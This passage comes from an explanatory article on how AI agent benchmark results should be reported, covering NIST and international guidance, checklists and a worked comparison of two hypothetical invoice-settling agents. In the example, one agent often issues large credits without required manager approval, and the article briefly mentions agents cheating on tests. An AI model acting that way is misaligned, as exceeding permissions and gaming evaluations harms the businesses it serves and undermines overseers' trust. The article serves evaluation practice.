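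Few results have been independently checked. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Of 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric, 94 showed a gap above the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of these gaps are probably due to chance, since the threshold does not account for sampling variation. In the earlier 100-task example, two single passes by the same agent would differ by more than five points over a third of the time.

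### What the guidance asks for

The US government's main guidance on benchmark evaluations is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The guidance is voluntary and covers language models and agents. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a broader testing framework for many kinds of AI system, including agents.

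According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats the number of runs per task as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty. It suggests publishing results for individual tasks and, as an emerging practice, releasing transcripts. It also asks evaluators to qualify their claims.

The Princeton researchers who developed the twelve-measure reliability profile want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in the final version. They also want reports to include the variation on each task, the worst outcomes, and the severity of failures. Claims should include whether a person will supervise the agent, because 90% accuracy may be enough with supervision but too low without it.

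*Best Practice* (July 2026) advises outside evaluators to run several trials per item, report uncertainty and keep full logs. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It does not cover agent evaluations or the interpretation of results, but it says many of its practices also apply to agents. For agents, it refers readers to sources including the NIST draft and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

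The table compares four of these documents, none of which is binding. "Required" means that a report without the item loses a point on the checklist or gets a reproducibility warning on its evaluation card.

| Item | Benchmark checklist | Evaluation cards | Network guidance | Princeton comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval or significance | Required | – | Advised | Variation per task requested |
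| Repeated runs | – | – | Advised | Requested |
| Rule violations | – | – | – | Requested |
| Run budget | – | Required | Reasoning effort only | – |
| Cost of the runs | – | – | – | – |
| Scaffold | Must say if it tests a model or an agent | Required, as "harness" | Out of scope | – |
| Ablation | – | – | Effects of prompt and setting changes | – |
| Human baseline | Required, or another non-AI baseline | – | Advised | – |
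| Trivial agent | Required | – | – | – |

None of the four covers the cost of the runs or success at several budgets. A benchmark paper could satisfy all 13 reporting items on the checklist with one run per task and an undisclosed token limit. The checklist has no item for repeated runs, so τ-bench gets no credit for introducing pass^k.

Guidance on rule violations is the least developed. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, by CAISI, the NIST center that wrote the draft, calls for shared practices in transcript review. However, it focuses mainly on agents that cheat on the test, and an agent can break a customer's rules without cheating.

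### A report on two agents with equal success rates

Suppose two agents, Ash and Birch, settle disputed invoices for a wholesaler. They use different models and scaffolds, but both have a reviewer, a second model that checks the work before the agent submits it. Each agent attempts each of the 100 test invoices five times. The developers tuned their agents on other invoices. The grader compares the final accounts with the correct settlement, and the main run budget is 4 million tokens.

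The table also gives results for six of the wholesaler's clerks. The ranges are 95% intervals for other invoices of the same kind.

| Measure | Ash | Birch | Clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 4 million tokens (%) | 64 (56–72) | 64 (58–70) | 78 (71–85) |
| pass^5 at 4 million tokens (%) | 50 | 20 | – |
| Successes with a rule violation (%) | 30 | 10 | 12 |
| Success at 1 million tokens (%) | 58 | 40 | – |
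| Success at 16 million tokens (%) | 66 | 76 | – |
| Cost per attempt at 1, 4 and 16 million tokens | $1.50, $4, $7 | $1.50, $5, $11 | $15 |
| Success without the reviewer (%) | 63 | 52 | – |

**Success.** The developers can say that the test found no difference in success at this budget, but not that the agents are equally good. If the agents' average scores on each invoice have a correlation of 0.5, the paired interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 7 points, so either agent could be five points better on other invoices. A do-nothing agent scored 5%, so doing nothing explains very little of either agent's score.

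**Consistency.** Ash solved 50 invoices in all five runs and failed 25 in all five. Birch solved 20 every time and failed only five every time. The 30-point gap in invoices solved every time is more than four standard errors, so Ash's developer can claim greater consistency. Birch's developer can't promise that Birch would settle an invoice again after settling it once.

**Rule violations.** Each agent succeeded in 320 of 500 runs. Ash broke a rule in 96 of those successes, mostly by issuing large credits without a manager's approval, and Birch did so in 32. Successes without a violation make up 45% of Ash's runs and 58% of Birch's. These figures support the claim that Birch settles more invoices properly, and Ash's violation rate is too high for it to issue large credits unsupervised. A person read 50 unflagged successes by each agent and found two missed violations in each set, so both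 violation rates are probably three or four percentage points too low.

**Run budget.** With standard errors of about four points on the differences, Ash is clearly better at 1 million tokens and Birch is probably better at 16 million. A claim that the agents are equal is therefore fair only if it states the budget. Birch was still improving, so 76% may not be the highest score it can reach.

At 4 million tokens, Ash is cheaper than Birch per success ($6.25 against $7.81) but more expensive per clean success ($8.93 against $8.68). A wholesaler that has to undo unapproved credits therefore has no reason to choose Ash on price.

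**Ablation.** Removing the reviewer lowers Birch's success rate by 12 points (interval 6 to 18) and Ash's by 1 point (−3 to 5). Birch's developer can claim that the reviewer helps Birch at this budget, but not that it would help other agents. Ash's developer shouldn't remove the reviewer yet, because this ablation measured only success and the reviewer may prevent some violations.

**Human baseline.** The clerks had at least two years' experience and used the same tools and written policy as the agents, without AI help. Each attempted 50 invoices, was paid hourly and had up to 30 minutes per invoice. Unfinished attempts counted as failures. The clerks did better than either agent at 4 million tokens, so neither developer can call its agent "human-level" at that budget. At 16 million tokens, Birch's 76% is too close to the clerks' 78% to tell which did better. The same judge found violations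 in 12% of the clerks' successes, so Ash's 30% isn't normal for the job. Six clerks are too few to represent clerks elsewhere.

### What full reporting costs

Testing both agents with and without the reviewer makes four configurations. Running each configuration five times on each of 100 invoices at three budgets takes 6,000 runs, which cost $30,000 at an average of $5 each. The clerks' 300 attempts add $4,500.

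The number of runs multiplies with each added repeat, budget and configuration, so the evaluator can save most of the money by not testing every combination. The design below runs each complete agent once per invoice at the largest budget and reads the results for smaller budgets from the same runs. It then adds repeats and ablations on a random sample of 40 invoices.

| Stage | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
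| Ten spare invoices, once per agent at 16 million tokens, to find faults | 20 | $180 |
| All 100 invoices, once per agent at 16 million tokens | 200 | $1,800 |
| 40 invoices, four more runs per agent at 4 million tokens | 320 | $1,440 |
| The same 40 invoices, five runs per agent without the reviewer | 400 | $1,800 |
| 20 invoices, once per agent with an announced limit of 1 million tokens | 40 | $60 |
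| Total | 980 | $5,280 |

The first stage follows the International Network's advice to start with small runs. The last stage checks whether the agents behave differently when they know they have a small budget.

Saving nearly $25,000 this way reduces precision. With one run per invoice, the standard error on the difference between the agents rises from 3.8 to 5.8 points. Ash's 18-point lead at the smallest budget would still be clear, but Birch's ten-point lead at the largest would not. The sample of 40 is large enough to show a 30-point gap in pass^5, but it could easily miss a ten-point one. The ablation covers only one budget, and it would reliably detect only losses of about 13 points or more, so it might miss the reviewer's 12-point contribution to Birch.

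If the result at 16 million tokens matters to the buyer, four more runs per invoice for both complete agents would cost $7,200 and bring the total to $12,480, still less than half the cost of the full design.

The evaluator should decide in advance when to add or skip runs. A developer who adds runs only when its agent is behind biases the comparison in its favor, because the extra runs can even out bad luck but a lucky lead is never retested.

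Skipping runs can be just as misleading, as Zhang (2026) found in *Evaluating Budgeted Context Projection with Unexecuted Companion Runs*. The paper compared two versions of an agent that answers questions about software. One kept all earlier tool results in its context, while the other replaced large older ones with short excerpts. Each version could make 12 more model requests after they diverged. If the first to run used all 12 without answering, the testing program skipped the other.

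The two versions tied on the 15 of 27 comparisons in which both gave an answer, with 12 correct each. Over all 27, the full version had 14 known successes and seven skipped runs, so its total could be from 14 to 21. The shortened version had 12 known successes and three skipped runs, so its total could be from 12 to 15. The shortened version could therefore be as many as nine successes behind or one ahead. A report on a cheaper design should list skipped runs as unknown and count runs that reached the limit without an answer as failures.

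The International Network does not say which practices an evaluator with little money should put first. It is sensible to start with the cheapest. The number of runs, the budget, the scaffold version and the cost should already be in the logs, and an interval across tasks takes only a calculation. A model-based transcript audit is also cheap. AgentPex costs two cents per transcript, so checking all 980 runs would cost about $20, plus a person's time to verify a sample. Repeats, ablations and human baselines cost much more, so an evaluator should pay for them when a claim depends on them.

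### Will anyone read a long report?

A manager choosing an agent may look only at the success rate, even if the developer publishes much more. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and all the policy specialists said people in their field have little time for technical details and so need clear conclusions.

Evaluation cards therefore show the same record in two ways. The default summary uses plain language and says what the benchmark measures, what its main caveat is and whom it is for. A research view gives the settings and metrics. For the invoice agents, a summary could say:

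"Ash and Birch each settled 64% of disputed invoices at the main budget. Ash was more consistent but often issued credits without approval. Birch did better with a larger budget."

The manager can read only the summary, and an auditor can check it against the full table. The interviewees generally liked the cards, but Reuel and colleagues have not yet done a systematic usability study, so there is little evidence that summaries lead to better decisions. A summary also lets its writer hide the worst result. For example, Ash's developer could name token cost as the main caveat and mention the unapproved credits only in the table. It would be safer for the buyer or an outside evaluator to write the summary.

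### Can a checklist prevent a bad report?

Checklists have not been widely adopted. Reuel and colleagues attribute this to the effort checklists take and to their overlap with other documents developers already fill in about their models. A developer can also complete every item without making the results any more trustworthy.

The model report that Zhu and colleagues wrote to illustrate their own checklist contains an example. It concerns BIRD, a benchmark in which a system turns questions into database queries. In a sample of 500 tasks, 11.65% of the answer keys were wrong. The checklist asks for a numerical estimate of the effect of such flaws, so the report adjusts each observed success rate p for the share of wrong keys, e:

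adjusted success rate = e + (1 − 2e) × p

The top system's score falls from 74.9% to 69.1%, with an interval of 66.8% to 71.4%, and it could rank anywhere from first to 13th. The formula counts every failure on a task with a wrong answer key as a success, even though most wrong answers would fail to match a wrong key too. An agent that does nothing and scores 0% would therefore have an adjusted success rate of 11.65%, and the weakest system on the list rises from 6.3% to between 14.6% and 18.4%. The report would still get its point for this item despite this flaw in the formula.

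A reader can catch such an error by trying the formula on the do-nothing agent, but not by using a checklist that only covers whether an estimate exists. Checklists are still useful for finding omissions, which are easier to spot than bad calculations and, judging by published work, very common.

Tying each reporting item to a claim would reduce the work and the temptation to fill in items just to complete the form. A developer who claims only an average success rate would report its uncertainty interval, the number of runs, the budget and the scaffold. Calling the agent "reliable" would also require repeated runs, crediting the scaffold for the result would require an ablation, and claiming "human-level" performance would require a human baseline and the conditions under which it was measured.

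Developers could still avoid reporting a damaging measure by keeping their claims narrow. Ash's developer could advertise consistency and never mention approvals. Evaluation cards partly address this by showing which fields are missing, without grading the report. The buyer should choose the rules before the test and require a count of violations whatever the developer claims, because the buyer will have to deal with the unapproved credits.
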